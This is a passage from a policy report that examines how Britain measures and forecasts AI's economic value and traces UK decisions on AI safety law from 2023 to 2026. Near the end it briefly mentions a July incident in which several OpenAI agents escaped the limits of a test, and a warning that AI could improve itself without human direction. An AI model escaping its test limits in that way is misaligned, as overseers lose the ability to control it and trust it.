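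They do call the results broad estimates, and they publish every coefficient, so outsiders can find the odd ones. Country rankings are fairly stable across their tests, but the trend over time deserves more suspicion. They attribute a 2023 fall in estimated AI investment in data and equipment largely to a lower share of AI patents. A reader of the headline series could easily mistake that fall for companies losing interest in AI in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

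Two of the paper's seven authors work at the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so regulators were well placed to know the figure's weaknesses, whatever use they made of it.

### Asking businesses

Instead of inferring AI use from patents, governments can survey businesses. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, which reported on 3,503 telephone interviews held between January and April with a representative sample of British businesses. It was the second round of a survey that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology began in 2025. Technopolis, one of the two firms that ran the first round, reported that 16 percent of businesses were using at least one AI technology and that 80 percent neither used AI nor planned to. A year later the adoption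 rate was 32 percent, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026).

With 3,500 interviews, the national rate has a sampling error of only a point or two, so chance does not explain the doubling. The 45 percent for real estate in Ingham's headline is less certain. If 200 of the interviews were with property firms, for example, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. Some of the national rise may come from people recognising AI in software they already had.

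Other surveys give very different rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. It came out in February, before the British interviewers had finished, so later adoption can't explain why its rate is twice as high.

The kinds of firm in the sample can make a difference of that size. Imagine an economy with 90 small firms of five workers each and 10 large firms of 500. Eighteen of the small firms and nine of the large ones use AI. A statistician could report any of these adoption rates:

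- 27 percent of firms use AI.
- 90 percent of firms with at least ten workers use AI.
- 84 percent of workers are at a firm that uses AI.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, bases its headline rate on enterprises with at least ten workers, counting both employees and self-employed people. Comparing it with a British rate that includes smaller firms would make Britain look further behind than it is.

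A survey's wording affects how many firms it counts as AI users. Eurostat gives firms a list of technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and counts those that use at least one. The US Census Bureau defines AI as systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and its examples include data analytics and image processing. A shop that has used sales-forecasting software for ten years could answer yes. But when the Bureau added AI to its regular business survey in 2023, it asked only about use in producing goods or services within the previous two weeks, so a bakery that used a chatbot only for its tax return could truthfully answer no.

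Even a perfectly measured adoption rate would reveal little about economic value, because it counts every firm that uses AI for anything equally. In the ONS's own business survey, the share of firms using AI almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, but the ONS reports no considerable change in the average number of AI technologies per business. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 15 percent reported that more than half of their staff use AI in their daily work.

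### Why firms may be wrong about their own gains

Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three.

The nine in ten could have answered carefully and still be wrong. Sales per worker at an ordinary firm can easily change by several percent in a year because of prices, orders or staff turnover, so managers would not notice a gain of half a percent. Across an economy the size of Britain's, the same gain would be worth more than £10 billion a year. Managers may also not know how much their staff use AI. Larger businesses are much more likely to tell the ONS that they are unsure how far they use it, and an employee who drafts letters with a personal chatbot account may prefer not to mention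 it.

Survey answers could just as plausibly overstate the gains. People notice the hour they saved on a first draft more readily than the time a colleague spent correcting it. A manager who argued for buying an AI system has a reason to call it a success, and faces no penalty for reporting an expected gain. Executives and employees also disagree about the direction of the effect on jobs. Executives in the survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 percent.

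Executives expected output to rise by only 0.8 percent, and most of the rest of the 1.4 percent productivity gain comes from employing fewer people. The economy gains the full 1.4 percent only if the displaced workers find equally productive work elsewhere. Otherwise, adding up the firms' productivity gains exaggerates the increase in GDP.

Despite these weaknesses, the British department describes current adoption and its growth as "a vital piece of evidence" for ensuring that the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan meets its objectives. The plan aims to embed AI across the economy. By the adoption measure, a firm that starts using a chatbot counts as progress whether or not it produces more. The survey could also inform safety policy, since interviewers asked about human oversight, rules for using AI at work and the difficulty of deploying it safely.

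### The AI Economics Institute

Better evidence would come from linking records of AI use to records of what firms earn and whom they employ. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a new body, run jointly by the Treasury and DSIT, that may be able to do some of this. The institute's role is to build data and evidence on AI's economic effects and to model what different paths of AI development would mean for the economy. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, chairs it.

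The Institute will explore which data it can use from the ONS and from HMRC, the tax authority. More than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to share insights about AI use across Britain. Researchers could combine these sources to test, for instance, whether firms that use AI heavily go on to sell more per worker than similar firms that don't. They would still have to rule out that better-run firms adopt AI sooner, and Yotzov and colleagues find higher use among more productive firms.

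This arrangement has a weakness because the AI companies with the most detailed records of how people use their products also benefit when the government believes those products are valuable. The UK government notes that each platform's data cover only part of AI use, but selective reporting by all four companies would be harder to detect than incomplete data.

The Institute does not set policy, and its research covers productivity, jobs and growth. It could therefore improve estimates of what AI is worth without estimating the harm a safety rule would prevent. It also plans to publish only "selected analysis", so outsiders may not always see the figures ministers saw.

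## Britain's forecasts: £47 billion, £400 billion and £120 billion

Britain's best-known figures for the value of AI are forecasts. The government released two of them on 13 January 2025. The press release announcing the AI Opportunities Action Plan gave a figure of £47 billion a year, and the plan itself gave £400 billion by 2030. Ministers have since turned to a third forecast of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion.

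The three forecasts don't all measure the same thing. But they still differ when converted to extra output in 2030 alone, at roughly £265 billion, £400 billion and £117 billion respectively.

### The £47 billion a year

The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) attributes to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) an estimate that AI, if fully embraced, could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. It says these gains could be worth "up to an average £47 billion" each year over a decade.

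The 1.5 percent figure matches a short box by Marina Tavares, an IMF economist, in the IMF's *Slowing Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024). Tavares ran two scenarios in a model fitted to the British economy. In one, AI mainly helps people whose jobs it complements, and output ends up almost 10 percent higher. In the other, AI also raises productivity throughout the economy, and output ends up 16 percent higher. Most of the gain comes in the first decade. Spread evenly over ten years, the gains are a little under 1 percent and 1.5 percent a year, which is presumably the source of Tavares's range of 0.9 to 1.5 percent. The press release included only the top of the range.

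Even in the better scenario, total factor productivity rises by less than 4 percent. The rest of the 16 percent comes mostly from capital deepening, meaning firms invest in more equipment and software per worker. Someone has to pay for that investment, and its owners collect the return. Officials wrote that backing AI could put more money in the pockets of working people. Tavares expects all workers to gain, but low-income workers would gain 2 percent and high-income workers almost 14 percent.

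In the IMF box, Tavares attributes Britain's high range to its advantages in digital infrastructure, workforce skills, innovation and regulatory framework. Some early government wording was more careful than the press release. The plan's entry in an OECD policy database, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, warns that the effect depends on how AI develops and spreads, and could be gradual. In July 2025 the Treasury minister Lord Livermore still quoted the 1.5 points, on the condition that Britain embraces AI "fully and safely", according to Parallel Parliament's *Business* (2025).

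The £47 billion in the press release appears to be a yearly step, with output rising by another £47 billion each year on top of earlier gains. The press release includes no working, but £47 billion is 1.5 percent of £3.1 trillion, which is about what British GDP might average over the decade. The figure is too small to be the average annual gain over the decade. If productivity grew 1.5 percentage points faster for ten years, output would average 8.6 percent above its path without AI, which is more than £220 billion a year even for an economy that stayed at its 2024 size.

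| If £47bn is | Extra output in year ten | Extra output over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| a ten-year total, built up in equal steps | £9bn | £47bn |
| a constant level | £47bn | £470bn |
| a yearly step | £470bn | £2,585bn |

Most people who read that AI could be "worth" £47 billion each year will think of the middle row. The government therefore undersold the forecast it was quoting, which is unusual for a press release. At least one trade publication, Intelligent Data Centres, misread the forecast in another way. Its headline, *UK Government unveils £47bn AI investment plan*, presents forecast output as money the government was going to invest.

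### The £400 billion from a Google report

The larger figure comes from Public First, a consultancy that Google commissioned to estimate what its products and AI were worth to Britain. In Public First's *Google’s Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), the methodology section describes how the researchers approached generative AI:

1. They took about 17,000 work tasks in some 800 occupations from O*NET, an American database of jobs.
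2. They used a language model to classify the tasks by how likely AI was to cut the time each takes by at least half.
3. They weighted the tasks by their importance to each occupation, and combined the occupations using American employment and wages.
4. They matched the American occupations to British ones.
5. They assumed that AI's full effect would take 10 to 20 years to arrive, as with earlier technologies of similar reach.

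This produces an estimate of the share of work that AI could speed up. The methodology section doesn't give that share or show how the researchers converted it into a value in pounds for 2030, so an outsider can follow the approach but can't reproduce the £400 billion figure.

Public First's £400 billion seems to be a level, meaning the annual gain in 2030. Public First equates it with growth of 2.6 percent a year, and a £2.5 trillion economy growing at that rate would be about £400 billion bigger after six years. If £400 billion were a running total from 2023, with gains rising in equal steps, AI would add only about £100 billion in 2030 itself. The distinction can change which of two forecasts is larger. BCG, another consultancy, advertises a £1 trillion AI opportunity for Britain, but as a total over a decade. If those gains rose in equal steps, they would reach about £180 billion in the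 tenth year, less than half of Public First's figure.

The Google report's revenue estimates are hard to reconcile. Public First expects the £400 billion to bring in £200 billion of revenue for public services. Elsewhere in the report, Public First estimates that an economy 16 percent larger, also a gain of roughly £400 billion, would bring in a little over £150 billion.

The assumed time span is a bigger problem. £400 billion is about 14 percent of the output that DSIT expects in 2030. If AI's effect builds up evenly over ten years from 2023, 70 percent of it will have occurred by 2030, and the full effect will be 20 percent of output. If it takes twenty years, 35 percent will have occurred by 2030, and the full effect will be 40 percent of output. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, which would raise the implied totals further.

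*Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, a second report by the same consultancy, Public First, has a central estimate of £550 billion by 2035. If both estimates were right, AI would add about £57 billion of output a year until 2030 and then £30 billion a year, just as most firms were getting used to it. The drop more likely comes from differences between the two models.

Public First states that Google supplied no additional data and does not endorse the estimates. But Debbie Weinstein, who runs Google in Britain and Ireland, promoted the £400 billion figure in the foreword as "not just a big number". The report also includes Google's requests to the government, such as "Innovation Impact Assessments" to keep regulation from becoming a barrier to growth. Google's involvement doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it is a good reason for a government to ask how the figure was calculated before repeating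 it.

Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), repeated the £400 billion figure but described it differently. Public First had written that AI could create over £400 billion "in value", while Clifford wrote that AI adoption could "grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030". A footnote names the Public First report, whose title mentions Google, but readers would have to open the report to learn that Google had commissioned it. The plan uses the figure to introduce recommendations on industrial strategy, "champions" for AI in key industries, and spreading AI across the country's regions, but does not mention it in the part about regulation.

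In October 2026 Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman on AI, asked what evidence lay behind the £400 billion figure and whether the government would publish the analysis. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, confirmed on 26 October that the figure came from the report Google commissioned and said the underlying analysis was already public (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Only an outline of the method is public, not the calculation. Narayan then gave the government's own more recent range of £55 billion to £140 billion, which he called "hugely uncertain", with a central estimate of £120 billion. That estimate is less than a third of the older figure, which he did not withdraw, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*.

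### How DSIT gets to £120 billion

This forecast is much easier to check, because DSIT has published its formula in the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer for a programme that aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. DSIT starts from an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over a decade.

The OECD economists behind that estimate, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, multiply three quantities:

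gain = improvement on each task × share of tasks AI can help with × share of firms using AI in their core work

For the first, they use 30 percent, an average of the three most precise results from experiments. The second varies by industry, from 50–80 percent of tasks in finance and software to 10–30 percent in farming and construction. Britain does well on this measure because the five most exposed industries make up about 23 percent of its economy, compared with about 15 percent in Germany, Italy and Japan. The third is a projection that follows the path of electricity in the slow scenario, computers and the internet in the medium one, and mobile phones in the rapid one.

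As a rough illustration, suppose AI can help with half of all tasks, improves each by 30 percent, and spreads to a further 42 percent of firms. Productivity would then rise by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.42, or 6.3 percent. Labour productivity would rise by more once firms invested in equipment to go with AI.

DSIT then converts the OECD's yearly growth rates into pounds. Its worked example is for the medium scenario:

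1. Adoption starts at 5 percent of firms in 2024 and reaches 47 percent in 2034, growing by the same proportion every year. By 2030 it is 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^(6/10) = 19.2%.
2. Firms have then reached 19.2 ÷ 47 = 40.8% of their 2034 adoption.
3. Growth of 0.97 percent a year for ten years gives a full gain of 1.0097^10 − 1 = 10.1%.
4. By 2030 the economy has 40.8% of that gain, which is 4.1%.
5. DSIT expects GVA of £2,840 billion in 2030 without the AI gain, and 4.1% of that is £117 billion.

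This number rounds to Narayan's £120 billion. The same steps reproduce the published range, giving £55 billion in the slow scenario and about £140 billion in the rapid one.

However, the formula double counts the gains from AI that firms were already using in 2024. Adoption that year is 5 percent, which is 10.6 percent of the 2034 level, so Step 4 gives AI a gain of 1.1 percent before any of the projected adoption has happened. Whatever firms gained from AI in 2024 is already in that year's GVA, from which DSIT builds its baseline. At 2030 output, the extra 1.1 percent is worth about £31 billion, or a quarter of the £117 billion.

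The starting gain is an artefact, because it differs between scenarios. AI had already raised output in 2024 by 0.7 percent in the slow scenario and by 1.1 percent in the medium one, but how much firms gained from AI that year can't depend on how fast other firms adopt it later.

A simple correction is to count only adoption since 2024, so that the gain starts at zero and still reaches 10.1 percent in 2034. This lowers the central estimate to £97 billion. A different assumption about timing, that productivity grows 0.97 percent faster in each of the six years, raises the estimated gain in 2030 to £169 billion.

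| Extra output in 2030 | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's published estimate | £55bn | £117bn | £140bn |
| Part of it that the formula places in 2024 | £19bn | £31bn | £32bn |
| Counting only adoption after 2024 | £44bn | £97bn | £120bn |
| The same yearly growth from the start | £67bn | £169bn | £223bn |

Only the first row is official. The others are recalculations from DSIT's published inputs, and they leave the OECD's ten-year growth rates unchanged.

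The steady-growth row is probably too high, because firms tend to adopt new technology slowly at first. But DSIT's own curve may be too slow. Filippucci and colleagues assume an S-shaped path, on which adoption speeds up and then levels off. DSIT assumes it grows by about 25 percent every year without levelling off, which puts more of the gain in the final years. An S-curve with the same start and end points, levelling off at 100 percent of firms, would put adoption at 22 percent in 2030 and the gain at about £136 billion.

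The adoption rates are uncertain. DSIT inferred them from a chart in the OECD paper. The OECD economists had estimated the British starting rate from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries, because British surveys were too different from those of other countries. If the true starting rate was 10 percent and everything else stayed the same, DSIT's formula would give £155 billion, largely because it would place even more of the gain before 2024.

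The official range also leaves out some of the uncertainty. It reflects different assumptions about the speed of adoption and the amount of software that developers build around AI models, but it keeps the improvement on each task fixed at 30 percent. Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge that experiments often test AI where it is likely to work well. If the typical improvement were 15 percent, the central estimate would fall by roughly half.

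DSIT also estimates that the training programme itself might be worth a little over £7.5 billion a year. It multiplies 10 million workers by average GVA of about £77,000 each and by an assumed gain of 1 percent. This is closer to the marginal effect of a policy, but it can't be added to the £117 billion, because trained workers are part of how firms adopt AI.

Ministers quoted the large range in Parliament ten weeks before DSIT published the explainer. In November 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules, would affect economic growth. Baroness Lloyd's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the OECD's productivity estimate and the £55 billion to £140 billion range. That range is the value of all AI adoption in Britain, but the question was about the Lab's marginal effect,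 which would be a small and unknown part of it. In March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she introduced the same range with the words "OECD analysis indicates", although DSIT had converted the OECD's percentages into pounds.

### Why economists disagree

Forecasts by academics and international bodies vary as widely as the government's. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an IMF paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026), reports that published estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity range from less than 1 percent to 35 percent over a decade.

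Early private forecasts were near the optimistic end of the range. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) reports that Goldman Sachs estimated generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, while the McKinsey Global Institute estimated 0.5 to 0.9 points. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate works out at about 0.1 points.

| Forecast | Country | Gain in output or labour productivity over ten years |
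|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | 1% |
| Bellon and colleagues | UK | 8% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | UK | 4% to 13.5% |
| IMF, 2024 | UK | almost 10% to 16% |
| Goldman Sachs | US | 16% |

Little of the disagreement is about how much AI helps with a given task. Bellon and colleagues assume a saving of 27 percent, the average from three experimental studies published in 2023, and Acemoglu used the same number. The OECD's figure, 30 percent, is close. Public First cites experiments on writing, programming and customer support, the same kinds of work that the three studies tested. The forecasts therefore all rely on a few early trials, even though they differ more than tenfold.

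The economists disagree much more about how many tasks firms will hand over to AI. With the same saving on each task, Bellon and colleagues at the IMF get a rise in total factor productivity of 1.4 percent in ten years, about twice Acemoglu's upper limit of 0.66 percent. They base the scale of adoption on the period from 1980 to 2014, when British firms automated routine work and the share of national income going to owners of capital rose by about 10 percentage points. They assume that AI will have an effect of the same size in half the time. The comparison is reasonable, but much of their result follows from that assumption. *Miracle or Myth*, an earlier OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, estimated a still larger gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year, which is between four and nine times Acemoglu's limit over a decade.

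The size of a forecast also depends on what it measures. In the IMF paper, AI raises total factor productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 8 percent, in the same model and year. The difference comes from investment in the equipment and services needed to run AI. Bellon and colleagues caution that British firms may buy some of those services abroad, in which case the output figure overstates Britain's gain.

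This newer IMF estimate, an 8 percent rise over ten years, is about 0.8 percent a year, or about half the 1.5 percent behind the £47 billion. It would give a yearly increase of about £24 billion by the reasoning that seems to have produced the £47 billion. The IMF economists expect a gain of 3.3 percent after five years, which is £93 billion on DSIT's baseline for 2030. That is within the official range and close to the £97 billion that DSIT's formula gives without the double counting.

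The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the IMF result is very sensitive to the price of foreign AI. Bellon and colleagues assume that AI keeps getting cheaper and that British firms can buy the best foreign models on competitive terms. When they add a 25 percent markup to the cost of foreign AI, the five-year gain in output falls from 3.3 percent to 0.5 percent. On DSIT's baseline, a 0.5 percent gain would be about £15 billion, far below the bottom of the official range.

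In the IMF model, Bellon and colleagues also account for regulation, assuming that uncertainty about the rules holds back 20 percent of potential AI adoption. They estimate that removing half of this constraint would raise output by a further 1.7 percentage points after ten years. The 20 percent is the share of executives who reported significant regulatory limitations in a survey by the accountancy firm PwC. But that share may not equal the share of adoption lost, because some of these executives may have delayed one project and others may have dropped AI altogether.

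The IMF economists also keep safety rules in place in their model. They remove only the half of the constraint that represents doubt about what the law permits. The other half represents substantive safety and accountability requirements, such as having a qualified professional remain responsible for a medical decision. A minister could cite this result to support a clear AI law at least as easily as to support having none.

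### If AI keeps improving

DSIT says the OECD range assumes no significant improvement in AI capabilities. Filippucci and colleagues based their judgment of which tasks AI can speed up on what language models could do in 2023. Their medium and rapid scenarios add more software built around those models but assume no improvement in the models themselves. BCG describes the OECD scenarios as assuming "expanded future AI capabilities", which is true only of the added software.

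AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, which is a strong reason to think the official forecast is too low. Better models can help with more tasks and help more with each one. Because the OECD economists multiply their three quantities, raising the improvement on each task from 30 to 60 percent would roughly double DSIT's central estimate, to about £235 billion. Cheaper models make adoption worthwhile for more firms, and Bellon and colleagues cite evidence that the cost of using AI has been falling by about 90 percent a year. They also expect current estimates to prove too low if AI speeds up research and invention.

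The pace of adoption limits the gains from better AI. The medium scenario already has the share of firms using AI in their core work rising more than ninefold in ten years, and a better model does little for a company that hasn't changed how it works. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity. The assumption of unchanging AI therefore probably matters more for 2034 than for 2030, when many firms will still be reorganising.

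Some forecasters expect much larger changes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) works through a scenario based on an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the world economy grows by 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent a year after that. By 2030, world output would be about 2.3 times its historical trend level. Few economists expect this, and DSIT's range includes no similar scenario.

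AI that could more than double world output in four years could also be catastrophic if it failed. The official forecast assumes that AI stays at roughly its 2023 abilities, so it excludes both the largest possible gains and the largest possible harms. Ministers would be comparing different technologies if they weighed £120 billion a year against the risks of much more powerful systems.

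## Britain's choices on AI safety law, 2023 to 2026

Britain has no law aimed at the most capable AI models, and as of December 2026 the government does not plan to introduce one. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided against binding rules in 2023. Keir Starmer's Labour government promised them in 2024 and then kept postponing the bill. Andy Burnham's government, formed in July 2026, has instead proposed some powers over AI developers in a cyber security bill.

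### The 2023 white paper and its impact assessment

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out the Sunak government's policy. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. The principles would have no legal force at first, though ministers expected to give regulators a duty to consider them once Parliament had time. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* (2023), the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells described this as swimming against the tide, since even AI developers were calling for robust regulation.

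The press release for the white paper quoted the sector study's £3.7 billion of value added. Officials did the actual comparison of costs and benefits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023). They set three kinds of regulation against doing nothing, over ten years and in 2019 prices:

| Option | Costs | Benefits | Net value |
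|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Regulators follow voluntary principles | £203m | £36m | −£168m |
| Regulators have a duty to consider the principles, with central support | £387m | £36m | −£351m |
| A new AI regulator and binding rules like the EU's | £7,567m | £57m | −£7,510m |

Officials preferred the duty on regulators, although it ranks third of the four options on these totals and doing nothing ranks first. The totals could have helped ministers reject binding rules, but they don't explain why officials recommended a duty over the cheaper voluntary principles.

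The benefits are so small because officials put a price on only one of them, the extra demand for AI products if the public trusts them more. They expected regulation to reduce harm to consumers, and binding rules to reduce it most, but they gave that reduction no value in pounds. They also called it prudent to prepare for regulating future AI systems with general abilities that might threaten human existence, but they did not include that risk in the totals.

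The table does show how much unpriced benefit each option would need. Binding rules would have to prevent about £850 million more harm a year than the duty on regulators, or about £12 per person in Britain. The duty would have to prevent about £22 million more a year than the voluntary principles. Whether either is plausible depends on how much harm AI does and how much of it rules can stop, which the priced benefits don't measure.

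Much of the gap in costs comes from assumptions. Officials assumed that an AI business would pay a tenth as much to comply with either of the lighter options as with binding rules. They also assumed that 40 percent of the 431,671 businesses using AI would act to comply with binding rules, against 10 percent under the duty. Combined with their other assumptions about who complies, and with AI users paying half as much as AI businesses, this makes compliance 37 times as expensive under binding rules as under the duty. The officials acknowledged the uncertainty and listed these shares among the assumptions they varied in a sensitivity analysis. *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, a separate study for the UK government, warns against considering only compliance costs, because regulation also affects consumer trust and may burden small firms more.

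Officials cited their own estimate that British businesses spent £63 billion on AI and AI-related staff in 2020, and their forecast that this would reach £387 billion by 2040. The 2020 figure is about six times the sector study's estimate of the AI industry's revenue in 2022, because it includes pay at firms that use AI but don't sell it. Officials used the forecast to argue for clearer regulation. It assumed that many barriers to adoption would fall, and AI businesses had told interviewers that uncertainty about the rules, not regulation itself, was a barrier to growth.

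Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) reports that in early 2024 a House of Lords committee wanted policy rebalanced towards opportunities. The same month, ministers answered the white paper consultation in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They kept the principles voluntary but accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation. In the foreword, they predicted that the British AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035, citing an American trade agency. That is equal to about 30 percent of Britain's GDP in 2023. Sunak lost the election that July without having created the duty that officials had preferred.

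### Labour's promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July, in weaker words and without naming a bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that legislation would come within a year. The law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The institute, which Sunak's government had founded in 2023, tests the most capable models.

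Two months later, Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan emphasised innovation and growth instead. Clifford called Britain's "pro-innovation" approach a strength compared with stricter regulation elsewhere. He recommended continuing to support and expand the institute, and funding regulators to build AI expertise. He also wanted every regulator to publish a yearly report on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. He suggested that ministers consider a central body with more tolerance for risk if regulators still had too little incentive to promote innovation. Starmer agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations.

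On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government's press release was titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The change mattered to people worried about discrimination by AI systems, but the institute kept its work on catastrophic misuse, which was the work closest to the manifesto promise.

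The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had meant to publish the AI bill before Christmas but now did not expect it before the summer, because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. According to the newspaper, the original plan was a short bill requiring companies to hand over large models for testing, and ministers feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

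The fear that a testing requirement would keep companies away is an economic reason for delaying the bill. To judge it, ministers needed to know how many companies would stay away and how much that would cost, but none of the well-known figures measures either. The £47 billion and £400 billion forecasts are also unlikely to have caused the bill's first delay, because the government published them in January 2025, after the bill had missed its first date.

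Copyright lengthened the delay. In December 2024 the government had proposed letting developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, and musicians and writers objected. Kyle then planned a single "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright, which tied the testing rules to a dispute that ministers did not know how to settle. A short bill on safety alone could have gone ahead without waiting for the copyright dispute. Parliament required ministers to publish an economic assessment of the copyright options, which they did in March 2026. beSpacific's *Report and impact assessment on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the assessment beside a BBC report that the government had backtracked after an outcry from major artists.

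By April 2026 the government was describing its position without mentioning a bill. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He answered that regulators should oversee nearly all AI at the point of use, according to UK Parliament. The institute's role was to build evidence about the risks.

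### Regulators and the growth duty

If Britain regulates AI where people use it, pressure on ordinary regulators also affects AI safety policy. For example, the Health and Safety Executive would investigate if an AI-controlled machine injured a factory worker. Since 2017, it and many other regulators have had a legal duty to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth.

Starmer's government pushed regulators harder to support growth. In December 2024 ministers wrote to regulators asking for ideas to raise growth. The following month they replaced the chair of the competition authority with a former head of Amazon's British business, and in March 2025 they promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter. Clifford's yearly reports would put similar pressure on regulators over AI.

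A regulator with a growth duty has to consider growth whether AI is worth £47 billion or £400 billion, so correcting a forecast would not remove the duty. The duty also has little to do with frontier models, because no regulator is responsible for them. Its effects would show up in decisions about hiring software or medical tools, where a regulator might approve a product a little sooner or investigate a complaint a little later. Those effects are hard to observe from outside the regulator.

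Some people who pressed for growth also wanted the law settled. In a Lords debate reported by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker complained that ministers had left companies "in a state of flux", having to prepare for measures that might be heavy-handed, and said this did not encourage growth.

### The Burnham government

Burnham reorganised responsibility for AI when he took office. Jonathan Reynolds became business secretary, and business and science policy were combined in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan stayed on as minister for AI with a seat in Cabinet. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan from a House of Commons select committee, places him in both the new department and the Cabinet Office. The committee also asks about an incident in July in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test.

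More incidents and calls for a law followed. At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan replied that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

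The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer can train on licensed material. Owners can sue a developer that uses their material without a licence, but this is not a ban. More importantly, British copyright law does little about models trained in California or China and sold in Britain. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its British claim over the training of an image generator because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

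Narayan was more open to legislation a few days later. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He told Parliament the same day that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents, and more use of AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had already found and addressed 1,352 such weaknesses. He was also considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and water.

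The government tabled an amendment to that bill on 19 October, with detailed rules and a consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise them if they refuse. A developer could fall under it indirectly, for example as a critical supplier to an energy company that relies on its model.

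That would be a significant power, but it falls well short of Labour's manifesto promise. The power depends on a model's connection to essential services, so a developer could face no duty before releasing a model that makes biological weapons easier to build. The bill was still in Parliament at the end of November.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs found ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no legal power to see models before release, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to halt a deployment. Their recommendations included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

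Burnham did not take up the idea of a frontier AI law when he spoke to MPs on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records his warning that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which it could improve itself without human direction. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

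On 6 December, Reynolds told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI, and that no country could pass one alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, though few people who want a law believe it is that easy.

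### Would a law cost Britain access?

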